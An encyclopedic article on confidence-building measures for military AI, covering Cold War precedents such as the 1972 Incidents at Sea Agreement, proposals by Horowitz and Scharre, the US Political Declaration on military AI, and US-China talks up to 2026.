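# Confidence-building measures for military AI

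## What confidence-building measures are and why they were proposed for military AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that one or more states take to reduce mistrust and misunderstanding, usually by sharing information, giving notice or following agreed rules. Examples include a direct line between two capitals and a letter telling a neighbour that next month's tank movements are only an exercise. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice during the Cold War. From 2020, a few American scholars proposed adapting it to military uses of artificial intelligence. They were Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania; Lauren Kahn, a research fellow there; Casey Mahoney, their co-author on the earliest paper; and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had earlier led the working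 group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons.

The proposal concerns wars that begin or escalate without anyone having chosen them. A hotline may help a government avoid misreading an accident, though it will not stop a government that wants to attack.

### Escalation that nobody intends

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study, distinguishes two ways a conflict can escalate against the wishes of those fighting it. One is accidental escalation, which results from a malfunction or an act that no commander ordered. For example, on 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

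Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but provokes a rival more than it expected. In late 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to signal that it would, but its signals were too subtle, and it did not realise that the United States had not understood them. China sent in its army, and two more years of attrition followed. Accidental and inadvertent escalation together make up unintended escalation.

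Threats are a poor remedy for inadvertent or accidental escalation, because deterrence works on a government that is deciding whether to escalate, and in these cases none is. The RAND analysts write that an adversary needs to be "enlightened" before threats can help prevent inadvertent escalation. Preventing accidents requires reliable machinery, clear orders and good procedures. CBMs mostly help by enlightening adversaries. The same analysts caution that a state visibly working to avoid inadvertent escalation may reveal how little it wants to fight, and so tempt a rival to escalate on purpose.

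### Four types, and the line between CBMs and arms control

When CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) appeared, its authors, Horowitz and Scharre, took their classification of CBMs from Marie-France Desjardins, who had set out four types in 1997:

- **Information-sharing and communication**, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises.
- **Inspection and observers**, as when foreign officers watch a manoeuvre or visit a base.
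- **"Rules of the road"** for military operations, such as how warships behave when they meet.
- **Limits on readiness and operations**, for instance a cap on how many troops may exercise at once.

In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, Desjardins argued that the idea had been oversold. She said that CBMs take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security between states, and can fail as easily.

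Arms control is an agreement to give up or limit weapons, features of weapons or uses of them, such as a treaty that halves two tank fleets. A CBM might instead be a promise to announce where the tanks will exercise, which leaves their number unchanged. The distinction is less clear for Desjardins's limits on operations, since a promise never to use a weapon in a certain way restrains its owner much as a treaty would. But CBMs are easier to negotiate than arms control, and Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, pointed out that they can even be tacit or secret. India and Pakistan, for example, had unannounced ground rules for exercises and flights along their border.

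That difference was much of the argument for using confidence-building measures for AI. Horowitz explained his preference for them at a March 2021 panel, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). AI is a general-purpose technology, he said, and "it's not like we had arms control for electricity." States could still "buy down risk" through openness, common standards and rules of behaviour. Kerstin Vignard, who supported UN cyber negotiations, told the same panel that binding rules on any disarmament subject were unlikely. Some governments would not even attend a partly online meeting on autonomous weapons.

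Horowitz and Scharre did not cover arms control in their report, but they did not rule it out. Megan Lamberth and Scharre took up the subject in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They judged a total ban on military AI unworkable but thought states might prohibit particular uses, provided each could verify that the others complied.

### The Cold War model

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 showed the United States and the Soviet Union how close they could come to nuclear war. Both accepted that a war might still happen, but neither wanted one to start without a deliberate decision. On 20 June 1963 their negotiators in Geneva signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up a direct communications link "for use in time of emergency". According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the United States wanted the link reserved for crises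 that moved too fast for normal consultation. In 1972 the two governments added the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for their navies and later became the favourite precedent of people who wanted something similar for AI.

Confidence-building measures became a formal concept in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, the product of a conference that included the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. The superpowers were lukewarm. Darilek (1998) recounts in *East–West Confidence-Building* that neutral and non-aligned countries pressed for the measures because they had been shut out of the main talks on forces in Europe. States were to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and could choose to invite foreign observers. The Act did not require anyone to disarm or provide a means of checking what governments reported. The reasoning was that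 openness would reduce the suspicion that secrecy breeds, which would lead to fewer miscalculations and make war less likely.

Critics of the Helsinki measures immediately saw that an attacker could announce an "exercise", invite observers and use the announcement as cover. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large manoeuvres near Poland's borders to intimidate reformers there, which damaged the reputation of voluntary notice. The next agreement, concluded at Stockholm in 1986, eleven years after Helsinki, was stricter. It doubled the notice period to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and made observers compulsory at larger exercises. It also let any party demand an inspection, up to three a year on one country's territory, with no right of refusal. Darilek credits much of the agreement's success to those inspections. This reliance on outside inspection makes the model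 hard to apply to software, because a visiting officer can count tanks but cannot see what a drone's program will do.

### How AI could cause unintended escalation

Horowitz and Scharre did not think the world was in an AI arms race. Military spending on AI was modest, and adoption looked to them like the earlier spread of computers. They were concerned about several ways things could go wrong as ordinary adoption continued.

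Speed could cause escalation even if no system malfunctions. Suppose one side lets its machines fire without waiting for a person. The other side starts to lose engagements because its people take too long to decide, so its commanders hand decisions to machines too, even if they would rather not. Fighting then moves too fast for people to control. The usual mishaps of war, such as fire on one's own troops or a strike that kills civilians, could set off a chain of retaliation before anyone had time to intervene, and leaders who wanted to stop might struggle to do so. Some Chinese scholars call this point a battlefield "singularity", and some American writers speak of "hyperwar". Software that only advises commanders could create the same pressure if the side that pauses to question the advice keeps losing.

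A machine-learning system may also do well in the laboratory but fail badly when conditions change. These systems learn from examples, and there are hardly any examples of the events that matter most, such as the start of a nuclear attack. People may miss such a failure because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or their own judgment. Horowitz and Scharre cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disregarded a false alarm of an American attack in 1983, as an example of a person using judgment to catch an error that the machinery could not.

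A system can also do exactly what its programmers specified and still make a crisis worse. An officer on a disputed border understands an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." An autonomous system, meaning a machine that chooses some of its actions without a human operator once launched, follows rules that somebody wrote before the crisis took shape, so its commanders have in effect limited their own options. It can inflame a dispute merely by crossing a border, and two rival systems reacting to each other might produce behaviour that neither side foresaw, as trading algorithms have done in financial markets. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in early 2021 that even the most advanced AI of the day could not understand broad guidance. That claim is now too absolute, because language models act on loosely worded instructions. Whether a machine would read a tense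 encounter as a prudent officer would is a harder question, and it remains open.

Competition makes all of this more likely by shortening test and evaluation, the checks a military runs before and after fielding a system to learn whether it works safely. Each side trims its testing because it fears the other will field a new system first, and each side's haste gives the other more reason to hurry. Horowitz and Scharre call the result a "race to the bottom" on safety. They cite the hurried introduction of poison gas in the First World War and Germany's spending on jet engines and ballistic missiles that were too immature to help in the Second. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) makes the same argument and attributes the danger to perception, since militaries may cut corners because they believe they are in a race, whether or not there is one.

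Militaries want autonomy partly so that a drone can continue its mission after losing contact with its operators, but a drone without contact cannot receive an order to stop. If leaders agree to a ceasefire while such drones are still searching for targets, the killing will continue and the truce may collapse. The historical parallel in the CNAS report is the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments' negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic.

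Finally, a rival may not know whether a machine's action was intended. If an autonomous ship fires on a patrol boat, the patrol boat's government has to decide whether the other side's leaders ordered the shot as a signal or the ship malfunctioned. A wrong guess either way is dangerous. An apology may not help much, because a government that had ordered the shot would also have reason to call it an accident.

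Horowitz and Scharre concede that neither of these last two problems is new. Human crews misbehave and lose contact, and governments have always had to guess what a rival's local commander was told. They argue, by analogy and reasoning, that autonomy makes these problems worse. Drones had already been involved in tense incidents in the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, but their report describes no crisis set off by an AI system's own decision.

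These routes can lead to both kinds of unintended escalation, accidental and inadvertent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes the two for AI in a policy brief. Escalation would be accidental if an operation that used AI, or tampered with an enemy's AI, caused failures nobody foresaw. It would be inadvertent if leaders deliberately acted on false information from a badly trained or insecure system. Better engineering helps with both, but a rival still has to be told what a machine was meant to do, preferably before an incident.

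### How the proposal developed

In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (*Orbis*, 2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney began their argument for CBMs with uncertainty rather than escalation routes. Rivals rely on implicit rules of warfare, a shared sense of which acts are routine and which are grave. When a technology has not been used in combat, neither side can be sure how it changes those rules. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued that talking could speed up learning that would otherwise have to come from experience. They also studied the conditions that had produced the early CBMs and concluded that such measures would probably fail today unless states adapted them.

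The CNAS report followed on 12 January 2021. It added an account of how AI might cause escalation and a long list of possible measures, from talks between academics to limits on AI in nuclear operations, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. Horowitz and Scharre offered these as "preliminary concepts for future research, discussion, and examination" and said they were not advocating any particular one.

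On the same day, eight days before Joe Biden took office, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) made the case to a policy audience in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* was closer to advocacy in tone. They wrote that the new administration could foster cooperation that lowered the risk of inadvertent conflict while still pursuing American military leadership. This addressed the worry in Washington that cooperating on safety meant falling behind.

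Later in 2021 Horowitz and Kahn published "Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures" in *The Washington Quarterly*. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) summarise its three categories of danger in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Accidents happen when AI systems malfunction. Inadvertent escalation comes from leaders or operators using AI inappropriately, a narrower meaning than RAND's. Unintentional conflict arises when uncertainty about how algorithms behave keeps states from signalling clearly to each other. Horowitz and Kahn also argued that CBMs can "start small" and build into formal rules, which suits rivals who trust each other little. States can modify CBMs more easily than treaties, as the *Orbis* paper had pointed out, but they can also drop them more easily.

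In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, included several of these ideas in its final report. The endorsement was not quite independent, since Horowitz and Scharre had both consulted for the commission, as Scharre told the CNAS panel that week.

By 2023 CBMs were also being proposed for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Shoker and colleagues reported on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab had held on the subject. Because private companies build most of these models, the participants wanted AI laboratories as well as governments to carry out the measures. In March 2024 CBMs were on the indicative timetable of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. That July the UN's disarmament research institute observed that various actors were now frequently invoking CBMs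 in different policy forums (UNIDIR, 2024).

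## The measures proposed, from rules for autonomous craft to human control of nuclear launch

Of the dozen or so measures in the CNAS report, the autonomous incidents agreement has the clearest precedent. It would establish rules and contacts for encounters between rival forces that use autonomous systems. Horowitz and Scharre modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, so the case for it depends a good deal on how well that agreement worked.

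### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews routinely harassed each other by flying low over ships, bumping ships on purpose, and staging mock attacks. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber making repeated close passes of the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. The United States had already proposed talks that March, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two sides signed an agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

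Raynova (2016) describes the agreement's rules in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. Ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, and keep out of the way of the other side's formations and of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, or shine lights onto the other side's bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side had to give mariners three to five days' warning of dangerous activity on the high seas. The two sides reported collisions and other incidents through the naval attachés in their capitals, and met every year to review how the agreement was working.

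In negotiating the 1972 agreement, the Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the US Navy would accept only general rules of conduct. The US position prevailed, on the promise that the two sides could return to the question, but they had still not resolved it 45 years later, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. An experienced captain can judge what "well clear" means in a given sea, but the designers of an autonomous boat have to define it in terms the boat can measure. An agreement for autonomous craft would therefore probably need the specific distances that the 1972 agreement left out.

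The best-known figure for the agreement's effect comes from *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), which reports that incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40 two years after the agreement took effect. The paper takes this figure from an earlier article and does not explain what counted as an incident. The figure is hard to reconcile with the historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, which, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's review, lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 for the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies combined, or fewer than ten a year. Either the rate kept dropping steeply after 1974 or the two counts use different definitions. Incidents clearly became rarer, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain, and some of it may be due to the general improvement in relations that produced the agreement.

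Periods of high tension are a better test. During the Yom Kippur War in 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and no serious incident occurred between them. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around a single vessel, the USS *Harlan County*. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in protest. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow with its complaints. In 1983 John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices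 stopped". The Americans had likewise changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

The agreement did not end dangerous flying. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) renews the call for an autonomous incidents agreement, but says the original reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly".

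### What an autonomous incidents agreement would contain

The CNAS proposal has four main parts. States would tell each other when they might deploy autonomous systems in disputed areas. They would agree on rules for how those systems behave when they meet another country's forces. Their militaries would consult regularly to settle questions, and a hotline would let them respond to an incident as it unfolded. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, though Horowitz and Scharre thought it should probably be in writing so that everyone would know what to expect.

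Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that if negotiations failed, a country could announce a rule for its own machines, such as that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired upon. If every country did this and also programmed its systems never to fire first, no machine would start a fight. They call this a "shoot-second posture" and compare it to announcing which side of the road you will drive on, since other drivers have their own reasons to go along.

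The rule depends on a machine correctly recognising that someone has fired at it. Suppose two autonomous boats follow the rule and one mistakes a signal flare for gunfire. It fires on the second boat, which is now under attack and can return fire under the rule, even though both have operated as programmed. Governments already let human commanders fire in self-defence, but a commander can consider whether the flash was a flare before firing.

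Rules of behaviour are much easier to verify than limits on the technology. Inspectors cannot judge a drone's software from outside, and letting them read the code would expose military secrets. The owner could also change the code the day after an inspection. If a rule requires autonomous boats to stay 500 metres from foreign warships, however, a warship's crew can check compliance with radar and a video camera. The crew does not need to know whether faulty code or a reckless order caused a breach.

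Observation works less well for rules about rare events. Watching a boat for a year can show whether it keeps its distance, but not how it will respond to being shot at if nobody has ever shot at it.

### An uncrewed boat opens fire

Imagine that country A's uncrewed boat fires on country B's patrol ship near a reef that both countries claim, wounding two sailors.

Without an agreement, B's captain knows little beyond where the shots came from. A's leaders may have ordered the attack, a remote operator may have made a mistake, or the software may have misread something the patrol ship did. Two more of A's boats are on the horizon, and the captain cannot tell whether they are about to fire too. The safest course for the crew may be to sink them. A's commanders could know even less if the boat had lost its radio link, and may first hear of the shooting from B's public protest. They cannot explain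 the shooting before investigating it, they are reluctant to admit losing control of an armed vessel, and B has little reason to believe an apology. By the time A has recovered the boat's records, B may have sunk the other two boats and A may have retaliated.

With an agreement, A notifies B a week earlier that armed autonomous boats will patrol near the reef and will fire only if fired upon. B's captain keeps the agreed distance, avoids anything that might look like an attack, and films the boats. When one opens fire anyway, the film shows that it broke A's declared rule. This does not prove a malfunction, since A could have ordered the shot. But B can now raise a specific breach and ask A over the hotline to pull the other two boats back. A can do so without admitting fault, and B's ship can watch them leave. Withdrawing armed boats from a reef A claims is a bigger concession than an apology,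 which makes it more convincing. At the next consultation, A would have to explain what went wrong and what it had changed.

This could still go badly. The other boats may also be out of contact, in which case A cannot recall them. A may have ordered the attack and falsely blamed a malfunction, though that excuse will become less believable if A keeps using it. Or a hotline call may go unanswered. In February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report that researchers at the time gave two explanations, that the PLA thought transparency worked to its disadvantage and that Chinese officers avoid bringing bad news to their superiors. Advance notice does not require anyone to answer a call, so it may prove the more reliable part of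 the agreement.

### Two hard cases

The United States and China already have agreements of this general kind. In 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up annual talks on safety at sea. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, it took many of its provisions from the 1972 agreement but left out the special signalling system that the Americans and Soviets had worked out in their first year. In 2014 the two defence ministries added rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft.

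Dangerous encounters continued after both agreements. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and China held the American crew for eleven days. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels obstructed the USNS *Impeccable*, a surveillance ship, and two of them tried to snag the cable it was towing. That May, two Chinese fishing boats came within ninety feet of another American ship, the *Victorious*. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* also lists an incident with the cruiser *Cowpens* in 2013 and others with patrol aircraft in 2014, 2015 and 2018. These cases show that the agreements did not stop dangerous encounters, but a list of individual cases cannot show whether the agreements made such encounters less frequent.

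Pedrozo, a retired Navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 negotiations and opposed a closer copy of the 1972 agreement, argues that such rules fit the US-China case badly, partly because an agreement between navies binds only navies. Most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from two civilian agencies, and the ships that targeted the *Impeccable*'s cable were commercial cargo vessels. An autonomous incidents agreement could have the same gap if it covered naval drones but not those of coast guards and fishing fleets.

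This cannot explain the 2001 collision, which involved two military aircraft. The problem there was that the two governments had different aims. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the PLA writes in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* that for more than twenty years the Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could meet safely, while the Chinese wanted the Americans to stop coming. When the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the reply was "You are safest when you stay away." By contrast, American and Soviet admirals both wanted to sail wherever they liked without being rammed. For a government that thinks the danger helps keep the other side away, agreeing to rules that remove it is a concession.

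The talks have at least continued. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two militaries met under the 1998 agreement in November 2026 and reviewed the year's compliance with the 2014 rules. In a February 2020 article, Zhou himself favoured measures for military AI on the 1972 model. The CNAS report described the article as a sign of interest within the PLA.

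The other hard case is prize law, which European states developed mainly between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries to govern what warships and privateers could do to other ships in wartime. Captains at sea acted largely on their own, so governments had to set the rules in advance, as the owner of an autonomous boat must. The rules covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves, and how to keep a captured ship's crew safe. Submarines had to surface to follow prize law, which made them easy to sink. States tried to regulate submarines early in the twentieth century, but the advantage of ignoring the rules was too great, and the First World War brought unrestricted submarine warfare.

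Horowitz and Scharre conclude that a good rule should be self-enforcing, meaning that breaking it hurts whoever breaks it. The ban on killing soldiers who surrender is self-enforcing because an enemy who expects no mercy will fight to the end. The shoot-second rule only partly qualifies, because following it could mean losing a boat to the first missile. That loss is smaller when the boat has no crew, and in peacetime a government might accept it to avoid a war, but this reason no longer applies once war has begun. Horowitz (2026) likewise expects an autonomous incidents agreement to work best in peacetime.

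### Marking, off-limits areas and openness about testing

States could mark their military systems to show how autonomous they are, using paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. This would help a patrol ship's captain, for example, who would behave differently towards a remotely piloted boat than towards one choosing its own actions. Militaries already use similar signals, as when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. Markings are easier to fake than missiles, so they are useful only if states have good reason to mark truthfully. Even an honest marking may mislead, because many systems switch between modes and operators have sometimes misunderstood how autonomous their own equipment was.

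States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two countries both claim. Compliance would be fairly easy to see, but agreement would be hardest where it mattered most, because a government that withdraws its drones from disputed waters may appear to be giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre think the idea has the best chance where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have arrangements to keep their forces apart.

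Openness about test and evaluation is meant to keep militaries from rushing unreliable systems into the field. Leaders could publicly stress the importance of testing, publish how their militaries test AI without giving the results for any weapon, or agree on common standards. The United States takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct them without sharing its own. Civilian scientists from rival countries could also work together on AI safety, as the American and Soviet space agencies did on the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975. The main drawback is that a rival that learns to test better may end up with better weapons.

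The 2023 OpenAI-Berkeley workshop extended the list to foundation models. In the proceedings, Shoker and colleagues list hotlines, shared incident reports, labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, joint exercises, shared datasets and evaluations, and system cards. A system card describes a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. They proposed watermarks partly in response to cases like the fake video of March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender.

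Workshop participants wanted system cards for military models to cover the danger of relying on them too much, so that outsiders could better understand an accident. Their example was a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon used in combat. The controversy that followed showed how hard it is to interpret what people and machines do together. The proceedings also discuss an older case of excessive trust, in which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian but kept quiet, believing the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system to be better than human judgment. Outsiders usually cannot check what a system card says, and a military has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate what its models can do. The participants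 also could not settle what should count as an "incident" worth reporting.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The first of the CNAS report's two proposals for nuclear weapons is that nuclear-armed states agree to keep a human in control of every decision to launch. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. A software fault could then not start a nuclear war on its own. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle of human control in November 2024.

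The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that was close to a dead hand. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz's 2026 article says that, in most accounts, Perimeter would first notify the General Staff when it detected a nuclear attack. If no reply came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to strike. The CNAS report adds that a fairly junior officer reportedly had the final say. If so, Perimeter might have satisfied a loosely worded pledge of "human control", even though it bypassed nearly everyone who would normally decide whether to launch.

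A government that doubts its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, has two bad options when its radars report incoming missiles. It can launch at once, on a warning that may be false, or wait and risk losing the ability to respond. A dead hand, a system designed to ensure retaliation even if the country's leaders are killed, takes away some of this pressure. Leaders who know that retaliation is guaranteed can wait to see whether the alarm is real. A ban on dead hands could therefore make a frightened state more likely to fire early, which is the kind of accident the ban is supposed to prevent.

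Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate, the less reason it has to take risks with automation in its nuclear forces. This would help explain why senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in nuclear command, and it suggests that North Korea or perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted. Autocrats may have a further motive to automate, since a machine will not refuse an order out of hidden opposition to the regime. But military leaders generally hate to give up control of their most destructive weapons, and Horowitz acknowledges that there is still little evidence about what states will do.

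If the argument is right, the states most willing to sign the pledge are those that least need it. Horowitz and Scharre see an advantage in this, because a state that signs because the pledge matches what it already does loses little if another signatory cheats. The pledge also would not cover AI in early-warning systems, so a human could make every launch decision and still be badly misled by a false warning that an AI system rated as highly certain.

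The second proposal would prohibit uncrewed launch platforms that can return to base, such as a bomber or submarine that carries nuclear weapons but no people. Missiles would be exempt because they do not return. A crew is a safeguard that does not depend on software or a radio link. If someone hacks a submarine's communications, the people aboard can still refuse to fire. Writing in 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed such a platform, and they thought states would find it easier to give up a weapon that none of them yet had.

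States with few nuclear weapons might again object. An uncrewed submarine could in principle stay hidden for years, and an uncrewed bomber could stay airborne for weeks with refuelling, which might make retaliation more certain and so reassure a nervous government. The United States chose to crew its B-21 bomber for nuclear missions. Russian officers have raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, though its details are unclear. Horowitz considers Poseidon more a torpedo than a platform, which would put it outside the ban. But in theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years, so negotiators would have to decide whether the ban covers such weapons.

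## What governments have adopted: the Political Declaration and the US-China talks

By December 2026, about 60 states had endorsed a set of general principles for military AI, but no two rivals had announced an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. The United States and China made a joint commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024 and agreed in 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

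### The ten measures

The United States presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 in The Hague, at the first of a series of international summits on military AI. It issued a revised version that November. The final text is two pages long and covers both software that only analyses data and weapons that act without a person. It lists ten measures that endorsing states "should" take.

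Three of the measures concern law and command. States should make sure their armed forces adopt the principles, take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within international law, and have senior officials oversee the applications with the most serious consequences. Two more concern personnel, who should exercise "appropriate care". Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should be trained well enough to know its limits and resist automation bias.

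The other five mostly concern engineering. States should reduce unintended bias, and developers should document their methods and data so that defence personnel can audit them. Every system should have explicit, well-defined uses. Testing should cover those uses for as long as the system is in service. If a system keeps learning after delivery, its owners should check that its safety features still work. Militaries should be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching the system off.

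Some of these measures are harder to carry out than they look. A large language model has no single defined use, so a headquarters that adopts one has to list the permitted tasks and test the model on them. A drone that has lost radio contact would have to detect its own unintended behaviour or stop automatically after a set time.

The declaration has no legal force and provides no way to check whether states comply. It does not require states to notify rivals of anything, and the audits are to be done by each state's own defence personnel. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides what is appropriate. They also promise to continue discussions with one another and to promote the measures to other countries.

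In the earlier example of the uncrewed boat near a disputed reef, suppose country A had followed all ten measures. Its boat would have been less likely to fire on the patrol ship, and A might have been able to shut the boat down. Country B would still have had no warning of the patrol, no agreed distance to keep and no one to call. The declaration can therefore help prevent accidental escalation, but it does little to prevent the misreading that causes inadvertent escalation.

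### What changed between February and November 2023

Under the February version, states were to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The November version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Losing the clause mattered less because most of the states that later endorsed the declaration have no nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022. But the clause was unusually broad, because the word "informing" arguably extended it to early-warning systems, which a pledge about launch decisions leaves out.

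The drafters also loosened the passage on "appropriate care". The February version included appropriate levels of human judgment as part of that care, but the November version dropped the mention of human judgment.

### Who has endorsed it, and what that is worth

The declaration had 32 endorsing states at the start of November 2023, 47 later that month, and about 60 by 2026. Most are allies or partners of the United States. China, Russia and India are not on the official list. Some secondary accounts wrongly include China, perhaps because it endorsed a separate, more general call to action at the 2023 summit in The Hague.

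States that endorsed the Political Declaration held their first full meeting in Maryland in March 2024 and divided further work among groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. It is unclear whether those groups kept meeting after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

Critics complain that the declaration constrains only governments that choose to follow it. A government that already tests its weapons carefully gives up nothing by endorsing it, and one that wants to cut corners can stay out, or endorse it and carry on as before. Supporters reply that it was never meant to restrain governments that don't want to comply. They expect it to help officials at home. For example, a test director under pressure to approve a drone early can point to the government's public commitment. They also think it gives a model to countries that are starting to buy military AI and have no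 policy of their own.

Both benefits are plausible, and neither requires China or Russia to join. They are also hard to measure, since endorsing states choose what to publish. The test director's position is only as strong as the government's commitment to the declaration, and in February 2026 the United States, which wrote the declaration, declined to endorse a new international text on military AI.

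### The A Coruña summit

That text came from the third summit in the series, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Thirty-five of the 85 states attending endorsed a declaration of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that around 60 states supported the documents from the two earlier summits.

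The new principles were not binding either. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, called for clear chains of command, and encouraged states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates said strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones observing them.

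China declined to join the summit's declaration, but its delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapon systems should always remain under human control and that China would keep its policy transparent. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports his remarks along with an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the newspaper Beijing Daily. Jin wrote that China found phrases like "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would lock in a Western lead while China was still catching up. He thought that the United States wanted to protect its own lead and preferred to write rules among allies, and that both countries doubted anyone could verify compliance.

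Jin's reasons, that the text is too vague to matter and that it would hold a country back, can both hold, because a government may well believe that a vague rule would constrain its own officers but not its rival's. His account of American motives deserves more caution because it is a Chinese journalist's interpretation, not an explanation from the US government.

### From the nuclear statement to the incident channel

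American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Reaching this commitment took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS (2026). It covers only that final decision, and the two presidents included no way to verify it.

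Little followed for a year and a half. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation, but CNAS reports that the two sides did not discuss it in depth. They did not agree to start a new intergovernmental dialogue until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By then the two countries had gone about two years without official talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called this gap remarkable given the number of incidents involving advanced models.

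Economic officials did much of the preparation. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the warning channel his priority in those talks.

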